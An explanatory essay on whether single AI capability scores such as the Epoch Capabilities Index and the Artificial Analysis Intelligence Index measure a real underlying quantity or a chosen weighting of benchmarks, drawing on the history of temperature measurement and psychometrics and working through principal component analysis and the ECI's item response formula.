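# Is the general capability of AI systems a discovered quantity or a chosen weighting of abilities?

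## What is being asked when AI capability is given as one number?

The general capability of an AI system means how able it is across many kinds of task, treated as a single quantity. Nobody can measure it directly, so researchers and companies give many models the same tests, combine each model's results into one score and publish the ranking. Laboratories, journalists and forecasters then use the scores to argue that one model is more capable than another, or that AI as a whole is improving faster than it used to.

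Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes one such score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses a statistical procedure to place models on a single "general capability" scale, based on their results on 41 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring the answers). Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes another, the Intelligence Index. It averages nine benchmarks in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general).

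In the autumn of 2026, the ECI and the Intelligence Index ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in opposite orders. On the ECI, Astra scored 166 and Fable 5.1 scored 164, as Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. On the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5.1 a 66 at the start of September, its highest score to that date, and MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* put Astra at 61. OpenAI, in *GPT-6 Astra*, introduced its model as the most intelligent in the world, a description that the ECI ranking supports but the Intelligence Index ranking does not.

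Part of the disagreement may be noise. For Claude Fable 5, a slightly older model with an ECI of 162.5, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, so a gap of two points is small by comparison. More testing would narrow the interval, but it would not show which of the two collections of tests to trust. By November both developers had released successors, and Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two models on the ECI, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first of 74 models, with a score of 65.

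People also use this kind of number to support claims about how fast AI is improving. Epoch AI drew separate trend lines for the best "reasoning" models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and the best models without that training. The line for reasoning models, which starts in September 2024, rises by 14 ECI points a year, while the other rises by 6. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two years before.

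People who rely on a single capability score can mean two different things by it. They may mean that the score estimates something models have whether or not anybody measures it. Epoch AI leans this way when it compares the ECI to an IQ test and says that it aims at "a broad, underlying capability useful across many tasks". Or they may mean that the score summarises a set of abilities that somebody selected and weighted, and that a different selection would be equally legitimate. Fletcher and Khan (2026) come close to this view in *Pathways to AGI*. They argue that each company's definition of artificial general intelligence influences what observers then measure, and they call any one-dimensional measure a poor proxy for the variety of human competence.

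Some benchmark designers are open about choosing what to measure. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 206 tasks from eleven domains, including chip design, biology and quantitative trading. The designers left out government and real estate because they wanted the domains where they expect frontier models to matter most, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first on the resulting test.

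The way a score is computed does not settle whether general capability is a discovered quantity or a chosen weighting of abilities. Artificial Analysis released the current version of its weighted average on the same day it launched its Progress Index, which it estimates with item response theory, a method from educational testing that infers a person's ability from their pattern of right and wrong answers. Such an estimate still starts from tests that somebody picked, and a hand-weighted average may track something real.

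### The terms, in a small invented example

Suppose four models, A to D, each take three benchmarks of 100 tasks, and the score is the number of tasks solved. The figures here are invented.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Law | Average, equal weights | Average, mathematics counting half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 32 | 20 | 24 | 23 |
| B | 40 | 44 | 36 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 80 | 60 | 52 | 64 | 68 |
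| D | 60 | 76 | 68 | 68 | 66 |

Even a score on a single benchmark depends on how people wrote the tasks and set the scoring rule. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes a case in which Anthropic's safeguards made Claude Fable 5 refuse some test questions. Evaluators could send those questions to an older Anthropic model or count the refusals as failures, and the two rules give different scores for the same model.

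A weighted average multiplies each benchmark score by a weight, the share that the benchmark contributes, and adds up the results. With equal weights, D leads C by 68 to 64. If mathematics counts for half and the other two benchmarks for a quarter each, C leads D by 68 (40 + 15 + 13) to 66 (30 + 19 + 17), even though the models and tests are the same.

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It runs from −1, where one falls exactly in step as the other rises, through 0, where there is no straight-line relation, to 1, where they rise exactly in step. In the table, a model that does well on one test tends to do well on the others. The correlation is about 0.8 between mathematics and each of the other two tests, and almost 1 between coding and law.

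A single ability could lie behind the pattern in all three columns. It would be a latent variable, which is a quantity that researchers can't observe directly and instead infer from a pattern in observed scores. A statistician could give each model one hidden level of ability, lowest for A, higher for B, and highest for C and D, and assume that scores on all three tests rise with it. One number per model would then reproduce most of the table, but not the change in the order of C and D between mathematics and the other subjects. The ECI is a number of this type.

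The last distinction is between kinds of scale. On an ordinal scale, only the order has meaning. Finishing places in a race, for example, give the order of the runners but not the gaps between them. On an interval scale, differences have meaning too. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is a convention. On a ratio scale, such as length, zero means none of the quantity, so "twice as much" makes sense.

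The same score can be read as a count of problems solved or as a measure of ability. Model D solved 60 mathematics problems and model A solved 20, so D solved three times as many. If we add 100 easy sums that both models get right, the totals become 160 and 120, and D's score is only one and a third times A's, though neither model's ability has changed. D still ranks ahead, but the ratio depends on the mix of problems, so we can't conclude from it that D is three times as good at mathematics.

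### Order, cause and amount

The dispute over whether general capability is discovered or chosen mixes three separate questions. The first is whether models can be ranked in a way that does not depend on the choice of tests. The second is whether one thing in the models produces the scores. The third is whether the numbers have meaningful units, so that a ten-point gain represents the same improvement anywhere on the scale.

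In the invented table, C and D beat A and B on every test, so no choice of positive weights can put A or B on top, though C and D could still lose on a test that was left out. Between C and D, the weights decide. Real rankings contain both situations. Artificial Analysis publishes separate indexes for fields such as law, healthcare and finance, weighting the capabilities in each to suit the profession. The Decoder reported that in the summer of 2026 Claude Fable 5 led all six of these indexes, while the models below the top group changed places from one field to the next. By late October, Artificial Analysis found that no model led all nine benchmarks in its main index. Claude Opus 5.5, the overall leader, was first on three, and five other models shared the remaining six. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* observes that the gap between the top models is shrinking, and when gaps are small,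 a modest change of weights can reverse a ranking.

A stable order would not show what caused it. Model D might beat A at mathematics, coding and law because it has more of one ability that all three draw on. Or its developer might have had more money and bought more practice material in each subject separately, giving D three stronger skills with no common source. The table would look the same in both cases, but the two explanations predict different effects from further improvement. Raising a shared ability should lift the scores on all three tests, and on tests that do not exist yet, while improving a separate skill in mathematics may do nothing for law.

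The inference also fails in the other direction, because a common cause can be real without settling the ranking of systems that are close in ability. Suppose one underlying ability produces most of each score, and C and D have the same amount of it. Each test also draws on particular skills, so if C knows more mathematics and D more law, their ranking still depends on the choice of tests.

Ranking models by capability is different from measuring how much more capable one is than another. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) calculated how fast the price of AI services is falling after adjusting for improvements in model quality, which he estimated as a latent variable from benchmark results. On that measure, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. He then removed the benchmarks flagged for contamination, the risk that models had seen the questions in training. The ranking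 of the models hardly changed, with an agreement of 0.998 between old and new, where 1 is perfect. But the yearly price change moved by 0.49 log points, two thirds of the original estimate, because the price index depends on the distances between models, and those had changed.

The claim that progress sped up also depends on the distances between scores. Comparing 14 points a year with 6 assumes that a point near 160 stands for as much as a point near 130. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. If that is right, the ECI is an interval scale. It is not a ratio scale, because Epoch AI fixed the range by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a model at 160 does not have twice the capability of one at 80. If only the order of the scores is real, someone could compress the upper part of the scale until both lines had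 the same slope, which would remove the acceleration without changing any model's rank.

The Intelligence Index has a more basic difficulty, because its scale changes when its tests do. On 9 June 2026 Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5 64.9, and a week later it gave the same model 60 on a revised version of the index. Fable 5.1's score of 66 in September and Fable 5.2's score of 65 in November also come from different versions of the index, so they are not evidence that Fable 5.2 is weaker.

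Even if a single hidden ability produced every benchmark result, the results would show which models have more of it but not provide a unit for how much more. To measure that, one must also assume how ability turns into right answers, and different assumptions give different gaps between the same models.

A score in good units doesn't necessarily reflect a single underlying ability, and the ranking it gives can still depend on choices. A triathlete's total time is measured in seconds, which form a ratio scale. But the organisers chose the lengths of the swim, the ride and the run, and a longer swim could produce a different winner. The total time is also meaningful whether or not a single triathlon ability exists.

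### What rests on the answers

Different uses of a forecast depend on different assumptions about what the score measures. Epoch AI extended its trend line for reasoning models to 1 January 2027, where it reaches 170, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176. Concluding that some future model will outrank today's requires only that the scores rank models correctly. Concluding that progress is keeping up its recent pace also requires that equal differences in score represent equal differences in capability. Predicting what a model at 170 could do in an office or a laboratory requires something like a common cause behind both benchmark results and performance at work, because the score is based on benchmarks alone.

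That last step is uncertain in practice. Hong gave six models, including the two that lead the ECI, real work tasks from Epoch AI's own staff, and none met the standard that the institute sets for its employees. The test covered only one employer's work and standard, and it does not show that the six models were ranked wrongly. It does show that Epoch AI could not tell from a top place on the index alone whether a model could do the job. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

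People discussing superintelligence usually raise the same three questions without separating them. If superintelligence means a system better than any human at every task that matters, order is enough, because such a system ranks above every human under any weighting of those tasks. Calling a system "a thousand times more intelligent than a person" requires a ratio scale, with a true zero, which neither the ECI nor a set of exam results provides. The idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build more capable successors that do the same in turn, depends most directly on cause, because the ability that grows must be the ability to build successors or must at least improve it.

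## What would make a capability scale discovered rather than chosen?

Temperature is the standard example of a scale that began with arbitrary choices and ended up measuring something real. A price index, by contrast, is a useful number whose weights somebody chose for a purpose. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether IQ is more like temperature or a price index, and much of their argument carries over to AI capability.

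### How temperature became a quantity

In the eighteenth century, thermometer makers could not agree on the temperature at which water boils. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) summarises the history from the philosopher Hasok Chang's book *Inventing Temperature* (2004). The best instruments differed by several degrees Fahrenheit, and in 1776 the Royal Society appointed a committee to address the problem. Air pressure explained part of the difference, but the air dissolved in the water also mattered. Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove this air. He could then heat the water to 112.2°C before it boiled explosively. Scientists eventually found that the steam above boiling water, at a standard pressure, gave a more reliable fixed point than the water itself.

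Two fixed points did not determine the temperatures between them. Suppose we fill three thermometers with mercury, alcohol and water, mark 0 on each where ice melts and 100 where water boils, and divide the space between into equal parts. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, shows that when the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26. When the mercury thermometer reads 75, the other two read 70 and 57. All three put these temperatures in the same order, but the intervals between them differ. To find out which liquid expands evenly, we would have to know the true temperature at each point, which is what we needed the thermometer to measure. Chang calls this circularity the problem of nomic measurement.

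De Luc tried to avoid this circularity by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, which he took to be halfway between the two in temperature. On his scale, where water boils at 80, a thermometer in the mixture should read 40. The mercury thermometer came closest, at 38.6, while the alcohol thermometer read 33.7 and the water thermometer 19.2. But De Luc assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat anywhere on the scale. The chemist John Dalton rejected that assumption, and nobody could check it without a trustworthy thermometer.

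In the 1840s the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault reasoned that if a type of thermometer measures a real property, thermometers of that type should at least agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of one kind of crystal read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. Air thermometers passed, staying within about 0.3 degrees of each other even when Regnault filled them with air at different densities. This was a good reason to prefer air, but it did not prove that air expands evenly, because two types of thermometer could each pass the test and still disagree with each other.

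William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a temperature scale that did not depend on any particular substance. In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale founded on Carnot's Theory* (1848), he called the air-thermometer scale "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference". He based his alternative on Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines, which produce work as heat passes from a hot body to a cold one. Carnot had argued that the work a perfect engine gets from a given quantity of heat depends only on the temperatures of the two bodies, not on whether the engine runs on air or steam. Thomson therefore defined a degree as the drop in temperature over which one unit of heat yields a fixed amount of work.

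Six years later he replaced this scale with another. James Joule had persuaded him that an engine converts some of its heat into work, where Carnot had assumed that all of the heat passes through. In the new definition, the ratio of two temperatures equals the ratio between the heat a perfect engine takes in at one and the heat it gives out at the other:

T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

Thomson's two scales don't depend on any particular substance, and both put hot and cold bodies in the same order, but they space the degrees differently. According to NYU's notes on a later chapter of *Inventing Temperature*, a body at 200°C on the air thermometer is at about 180 on the 1848 scale and within a fifth of a degree of 200 on the 1854 scale, counted from the melting point of ice. The physicist Wayne Saslow (2020) explains that the first scale was logarithmic, and that Thomson had not realised he needed a further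 criterion to fix the spacing. The spacing affects any claim about growth, because a furnace whose temperature doubles every hour on the 1854 scale rises by equal steps on the 1848 scale. The 1854 scale also has a true zero, while on the 1848 scale the coldest possible state is infinitely far down.

Physicists still had to connect the definition to instruments, because real gases do not behave exactly like the theory's ideal gas. Joule and Thomson measured the discrepancy with thermometers that were slightly wrong. Later physicists used such measurements to correct the thermometers, and could then repeat the process with better ones. Chang calls this epistemic iteration, in which researchers start from a standard they know to be imperfect and use it to improve that standard. Physicists gained confidence when separate methods agreed. For example, Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point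 of mercury with an air thermometer, an electrical thermocouple and alcohol thermometers, and all of them gave about −40°C.

Scientists chose the fixed points, the fluids and the size of the degree for measuring temperature, but they could not decide how much work a perfect engine can do or whether Pouillet's instruments would agree.

### Prices and development

A price index has no equivalent of the heat engine. Suppose rents rise by 10% and electronics prices fall by 10%. A household that spends four times as much on rent as on electronics faces inflation of 6%. For a household with the opposite habits, prices fall by 6%. Both figures are correct, and neither is the "true" change in prices. Statistical offices usually weight each price by what the average household spends. They mainly choose the index's purpose, because once they have decided whose cost of living to measure, they can take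 most of the weights from spending surveys.

The weights in the Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme publishes for most countries, are chosen rather than discovered. The index combines life expectancy, schooling and national income per person, and gives the three equal weight. No survey could show that equal weights are correct. The index still reflects a real pattern, because people in richer countries tend to live longer and have more schooling. But if somebody proposed counting schooling double, the United Nations could object only that this made the index a worse summary for its purposes, not that it got a measurement wrong.

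### What causes what

Temperature and development differ in the direction of cause. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), distinguish two kinds of measure. In a reflective measure, a common cause produces the indicators. Their example is a questionnaire about dominance, with statements such as "I would make a good military leader". Being dominant leads people to agree with many of the statements. In a formative measure, the indicators make up the quantity. Socioeconomic status is of this kind if we compute it from income, education and neighbourhood. A pay rise increases a person's status, not the other way round.

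Data can contradict the reflective model. If dominance alone links the answers, then among equally dominant people, agreement with one statement should not help us predict agreement with another. Statisticians call this local independence. The formative model doesn't require it, so we can add up income and education whether or not they are related.

Borsboom and his colleagues also argue that anyone who treats a score as an estimate must accept that it reflects something real, because an estimate can only be wrong if there is a true value. By this reasoning, the 90% interval that Epoch AI gives for each model on the ECI makes sense only if the model has a true level of capability. But the interval could be read more modestly, as the range in which the score would probably fall if the model took more tests of the same kind, and someone who thinks of the ECI as a summary could accept that reading.

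A good statistical fit is weaker evidence for a common cause than it looks. Borsboom and his colleagues cite a 1978 demonstration in which people tossed coins and a researcher treated the results as answers to test questions. The data fitted a standard model of a hidden ability perfectly, even though the results were due to chance.

Researchers sometimes mistake a formative score for a reflective one. Borsboom (2006) gives the example of the "Big Five" personality traits in *The Attack of the Psychometricians*. Psychologists had found the five traits with principal component analysis, which compresses many scores into a few weighted sums. A weighted sum can't cause the scores that went into it, but some of them described the traits as biological tendencies that shape behaviour. When they fitted a model in which five traits do cause the answers, it did not match the data. They blamed the method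 used to test the model, but Borsboom thinks they had misinterpreted the components.

More analysis of the same scores would not have resolved this. *Formative and Reflective Models*, an article on a widely used family of test models, points out that such models describe correlations, which alone can't distinguish a hidden cause from a composite. To tell them apart, someone has to change something and see what follows. For example, holding a match to one thermometer in a room raises only that reading, but lighting the stove raises all of them, which shows that the room's temperature is a common cause of the readings.

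### The dispute over IQ

IQ has some features of a reflective measure. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and in 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman attributed this to a general intelligence. Lewis (2026) acknowledges in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that IQ also predicts things outside the test fairly well, such as school results and job performance.

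Psychologists choose the units of IQ, however. They set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15. In the classical procedure, they rank people by their total marks and then space the ranks so that the scores form a bell curve. The step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 because of this procedure, not because anyone has found that the two steps represent the same amount of intelligence.

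The psychologist Joel Michell goes further. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008), he argues that psychometrics, the science of mental testing, rests on the assumption that abilities are quantities. We may be able to say that one person is abler than another even if there is no fact about how much abler. For length, such facts exist, because the difference between any two lengths is itself a length. Psychologists would need evidence that ability works the same way, and Michell knows of no research programme that has looked for it. He blames S. S. Stevens's 1946 definition of measurement as assigning numerals according to rules. Under that definition, any scoring procedure counts as measurement, so the question of whether ability is a quantity never arises. Michell calls psychometrics pathological because psychometricians accept their central hypothesis without testing it and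 without noticing that they have done so. He adds that psychologists gained prestige and research money by presenting their subject as quantitative.

In a review of Michell's work, the statistician Cosma Shalizi agrees that Spearman's theory requires quantities. He writes that one would expect psychologists to have investigated whether these quantities exist, but that this "has conspicuously not happened".

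Michell's charge extends to item response theory, a family of methods that Artificial Analysis uses for its Progress Index and the ECI also draws on. Textbooks usually list three assumptions: a single hidden trait affects the answers, nothing else systematically links them, and the chance of a right answer follows a curve of a particular shape. They leave out a fourth, that the trait is a quantity. When the data don't fit, researchers doubt one of the listed assumptions or discard the misfitting questions. Michell objects that researchers who discard questions until the rest fit have made the test match the model without checking whether the trait is a quantity.

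Borsboom and Mellenbergh answered an earlier version of this argument in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological* (2004). They accept the argument for older methods but not for item response theory. In their view, researchers who use item response theory work as other scientists do, by supposing that an unobservable quantity exists, deriving predictions and rejecting the model if the predictions fail. These researchers can't test the supposition separately from their other assumptions, but scientists never test a hypothesis in complete isolation. Michell replied in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* that his charge was against psychometricians, not their models.

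The two sides disagree less than the word "pathological" suggests. Borsboom and Mellenbergh concede that the models don't directly test whether a trait is quantitative. Michell says he would withdraw the charge against anyone who openly assumed that a trait was quantitative and admitted that somebody still had to check. A developer of an AI capability index could easily meet this standard by stating that equal steps in the index are an assumption.

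The amounts may exist, with present tests too crude to reveal them. Larroulet Philippi, in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?* (2024), separates this problem, which better tests could solve, from the claim that there are no amounts to find, which better tests would not address. Michell has argued for that claim in later work, and Larroulet Philippi illustrates the argument with depression. Suppose Anna is more depressed than Ben because she is more prone to suicidal thoughts, and Ben is more depressed than Carl because he is more vulnerable to anxiety. The two differences are of different kinds, so there may be no answer to which is larger. The same could be true of AI models if one improves on its predecessor by making fewer arithmetic errors and the next improves on it by finding original proofs.

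Larroulet Philippi does not think this is conclusive, because researchers who hope to measure such attributes need not accept Michell's description of them. Medieval followers of Aristotle wrongly thought that each degree of heat was a different quality. But this example shows only that an attribute that seems to lack amounts may have them. Larroulet Philippi leaves it to the researchers to show that the attributes they hope to measure do.

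### Is any definition as good as another?

If nobody can show that capability is a quantity, one response is to stop talking about it. We would still have benchmark results, prices and records of what people use models for, but there would be no fact about which of these came closest to a model's "true" capability. Philosophers call this kind of position deflationary.

Lewis is sceptical of every existing capability scale but rejects part of this view. Six right answers against four do not make one person 50% better at mathematics than another, and Lewis takes this to be true, not just a convention. If the fully deflationary view were right, it could not be true, because there would be nothing for the marks to misrepresent. Some definitions of a vague trait are also plainly bad, such as measuring musicianship by how fast a person can play the notes, or the happiness of a childhood by the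 cost of the birthday presents. People can even compare some differences in a trait that has no agreed unit. For example, the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States.

A deflationist could reply that speed is a bad definition of musicianship only because of what we want from musicians, so the judgment still depends on our purposes. On this view, the definition fails as a summary, as a price index that left out food would. Even without that reply, Lewis's argument rules out the worst definitions but does not select a best one. Two sensible people could agree that typing speed is irrelevant to an AI model's capability and still disagree about how much law should count against mathematics. Lewis accepts this limit. He thinks we can tell that capability is closer to one scale than to an absurd distortion of it, but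 that measuring distances usefully requires much more.

He also doubts that the measurement of AI capability will develop as the measurement of temperature did. The liquids in early thermometers all expanded roughly in step, whereas some measures of AI progress rise linearly and others exponentially. AI researchers also have few fixed points like freezing and boiling, and people's intuitions about how capable the models are differ widely. But Lewis notes that the laws relating a language model's prediction errors to the scale of its training are fairly regular and might one day support a better theory.

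### Four tests for a capability score

Regnault's requirement, applied to AI, is that different test batteries (collections of benchmarks) should give the same ranking of models. If two groups choose their benchmarks independently and get the same ranking, then the ranking does not depend much on who chose. The choices need to be independent because two batteries full of coding problems would agree just because both test coding. Agreement would still not prove a common cause. Development indices with different weights would all rank Norway above Chad, because Norway is ahead on every component.

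A score that captures something general should also predict results on tasks its makers left out. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used this test to compare ways of extracting abilities from language models' results on a public leaderboard. With the existing methods, the strongest factor seemed to be largely a stand-in for model size. Kearns built an alternative that treats size as an influence on abilities rather than an ability, and it predicted the held-out tasks more accurately than the existing method based on size and performance. But formative measures can pass this test too. Socioeconomic status, for example, may help predict a person's health without being a hidden cause of her income and education.

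Evidence about causes has to come from experiments that change one ability and test whether others change too. Suppose a developer trains a model further on mathematics alone. If its results in law also improve, the two abilities are connected. If only mathematics improves, the overall score rises just because mathematics is part of it, as socioeconomic status rises after a pay rise because income is part of it. The intervention has to be narrow, because broader training could strengthen many separate skills at once. Even if a narrow intervention improves other abilities, one ability may be helping another directly, with no single ability behind both. AI researchers can run such experiments more easily than psychologists can. Lewis points out that models do not get tired, that experimenters can reset them, and that disabling part of a model raises fewer moral problems than doing so to a person.

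The last test is whether there is a reason, other than convention, to treat equal steps on the scale as equal amounts. The size of a unit is always a convention, and temperature is no less real for being measured in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. Thomson found a reason for equal steps in the work of heat engines, and money provides one for a price index. The only basis for equal steps in IQ is the bell curve that scores are fitted to. For a capability score, the reason would have to be something outside the tests that increases by the same amount with every ten points, whether at the bottom of the scale or the top. One such reason may not be enough, because Thomson based two scales on the physics of engines, and they disagreed about whether the step from 100 to 200 on the air thermometer was as large as the step from 0 to 100.

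## How is one capability score computed from many tests?

Two statistical methods can turn a table of benchmark results into one number per model without anyone setting the weights directly. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. The ECI's method assumes each model has a hidden level of capability and estimates the level that best explains its results. Both methods still depend on what people choose to put in the table, and some of those choices can reverse a ranking.

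### Principal component analysis

In the invented table from earlier, models A to D took tests in mathematics, coding and law. We first standardise the scores by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation. All three tests then have an average of 0 and the same spread, so no test dominates just because its marks vary more. Model C's 80 in mathematics becomes 1.34, because it is 1.34 standard deviations above the average.

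Next we calculate the correlation between every pair of tests and arrange the results in a square, the correlation matrix:

| | Mathematics | Coding | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Coding | 0.78 | 1 | 0.998 |
| Law | 0.80 | 0.998 | 1 |

We then find the weights that make the weighted sum of standardised scores vary most between models. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise we could increase the variation just by making every weight larger. These weights form the matrix's first eigenvector, and here they are 0.54 for mathematics and 0.59 each for coding and law.

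Because the weights form an eigenvector, multiplying each correlation in a test's row by the weight of the test it refers to, then adding the results, gives that test's own weight times a constant. For mathematics, the sum is 0.54 × 1 + 0.59 × 0.78 + 0.59 × 0.80, or 1.47, which is 2.72 times 0.54. The constant is the same for the other two tests. So a test gets a large weight by correlating with other tests that have large weights. Coding and law each outweigh mathematics because they nearly duplicate each other in this table.

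The constant, called the eigenvalue, also measures how much of the variation the weighted sum captures. Three standardised tests have a total variance of 3, so an eigenvalue of 2.72 means the weighted sum captures 91% of it. Researchers often also report each test's loading, which is its correlation with the weighted sum. The loading equals the test's weight times the square root of the eigenvalue, which gives 0.90 for mathematics and 0.98 for the other two tests.

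Now suppose somebody adds two more mathematics tests, so similar to the first that every model gets the same score on all three. The weights become 0.46 for each mathematics test, 0.43 for coding and 0.44 for law, and the ranking changes:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Law | First component, three tests | First component, five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.34 | −1.27 | −1.34 | −2.28 | −2.97 |
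| B | −0.45 | −0.54 | −0.45 | −0.83 | −1.04 |
| C | 1.34 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 1.25 | 2.21 |
| D | 0.45 | 1.39 | 1.34 | 1.86 | 1.79 |

C now leads instead of D, though no model has changed. Mathematics' share of the total weight has risen from 31% to 61%. In a plain average, it would have risen by about as much, from 33% to 60%, so the statistical method doesn't protect the score against duplicated tests. It also doesn't reveal the duplication, because the first component still captures 90% of the variation.

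Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this method to the data behind the ECI. The first component captured about half of the variation. Its largest weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. FrontierMath appears twice because its three easier tiers count as a separate benchmark, with a weight of 0.25. The hardest tier does not duplicate the others, but merging the two benchmarks would have changed the weights.

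### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the ECI. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b follows a formula:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The function σ, which statisticians call a link function, connects the hidden capability to a score with an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

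To get from a score s back to a capability, we reverse the formula:

C = D + (1/α) × ln(s / (1 − s))

On a benchmark with a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0, a model's capability is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its right answers to its wrong ones. A score of 50% gives a ratio of 1 and a capability of 0. A score of 27% gives a ratio of 0.27/0.73, or 0.37, and a capability of about −1. Scores of 88% and 95% give capabilities of about 2 and 3. Moving from −1 to 0 therefore raises the score by 23 percentage points, while moving from 2 to 3 raises it by only 7. The formula assumes that these two steps are equal gains in capability.

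The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. Between an ECI of 140 and 150, a model's expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. A benchmark tends to have a steep slope if its tasks are all about equally hard, because a model that can solve some of them needs only a little more capability to solve most of them.

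The formula also lets us compare models that never took the same test. Suppose all slopes are 1, an old model took only an easy test, a new model took only a hard test, and a third model took both. We set the easy test's difficulty at 0. The old model scored 27% on it, so its capability is −1. The third model scored 88% on the easy test, so its capability is 2. It scored 27% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is one unit above the model's capability, at 3. The new model scored 50% on the hard test, so its capability is also 3, four units above the old model's.

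This comparison relies entirely on the third model. If its developer had trained it for the kind of task in the hard test, it might have scored 50% there. The estimates of the hard test's difficulty and the new model's capability would then both be 2, even though the new model gave the same answers. If many models link the tests, such errors can cancel out, unless most of those models have the same speciality.

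Ho and colleagues had 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Their program adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty for extreme estimates. Epoch AI has since moved to a Bayesian version, which calculates a range of plausible values for each quantity and allows for some benchmarks being noisier than others. The published ECI is the average of the range for a model's capability.

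The fit can't determine the zero point or the size of the unit, however much data there is. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the differences between them, so the predicted scores stay the same. They also stay the same if we double every capability and difficulty and halve every slope. Researchers therefore have to set the zero point and unit by convention. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, at 0 and its slope at 1. On that scale, GPT-4's estimated capability was 1.60 and GPT-5's, on its high setting, was 2.65.

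For the published index, Epoch AI shifts and stretches the results to fit the anchors mentioned earlier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It had not changed these anchors by the start of December 2026. One ECI point is therefore a twentieth of the distance between those two models. If their raw capabilities were 1 and 3, a model with a raw capability of 4 would get 160. The anchors have no margin of error, and every other model's margin of error applies to its position relative to them. The choice of anchors is harmless for most purposes, because different anchors would change every number in the index but not the order of the models, nor the fact that one trend line rises more than twice as fast as another.

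### Where people decide

Other choices do affect the ranking. The table compares the main ones in Epoch AI's two analyses.

| Decision | Principal component analysis | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Created in 2023 or later | Diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, plus some older ones |
| Models | At least 8 scores | At least 4 scores between 10% and 90% |
| Missing scores | Estimated from the 5 most similar models | Left blank |
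| Dimensions | Several, of which the first is "general capability" | One, by assumption |

The criteria for benchmarks leave a lot of room for judgment. A benchmark also has to give scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI leaves out WebDev Arena, which uses a chess-style rating system. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* reports that the general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests. Epoch AI had to add 34 to build a separate Cyber ECI. A model that became much better only at hacking would therefore score hardly any higher on the general index.

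The ECI has the same problem with duplicates. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would in effect double its weight in the fit, even though the questions and answers would be the same. This happens because the method uses each benchmark's average score. Methods that use the answers to individual questions would avoid this problem, but many benchmarks don't publish those answers.

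The correlations depend on which models are tested. In the invented table, mathematics and law correlate at 0.80 across the four models. Without the two weak models, A and B, the correlation would be −1, because C scores higher than D in mathematics but lower in law. Two models are far too few for a real analysis, but the effect also occurs in larger groups. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports a principal component analysis of 39 models from 2019 to 2025. Such a long period includes both very weak and strong models, which tends to raise the correlations.

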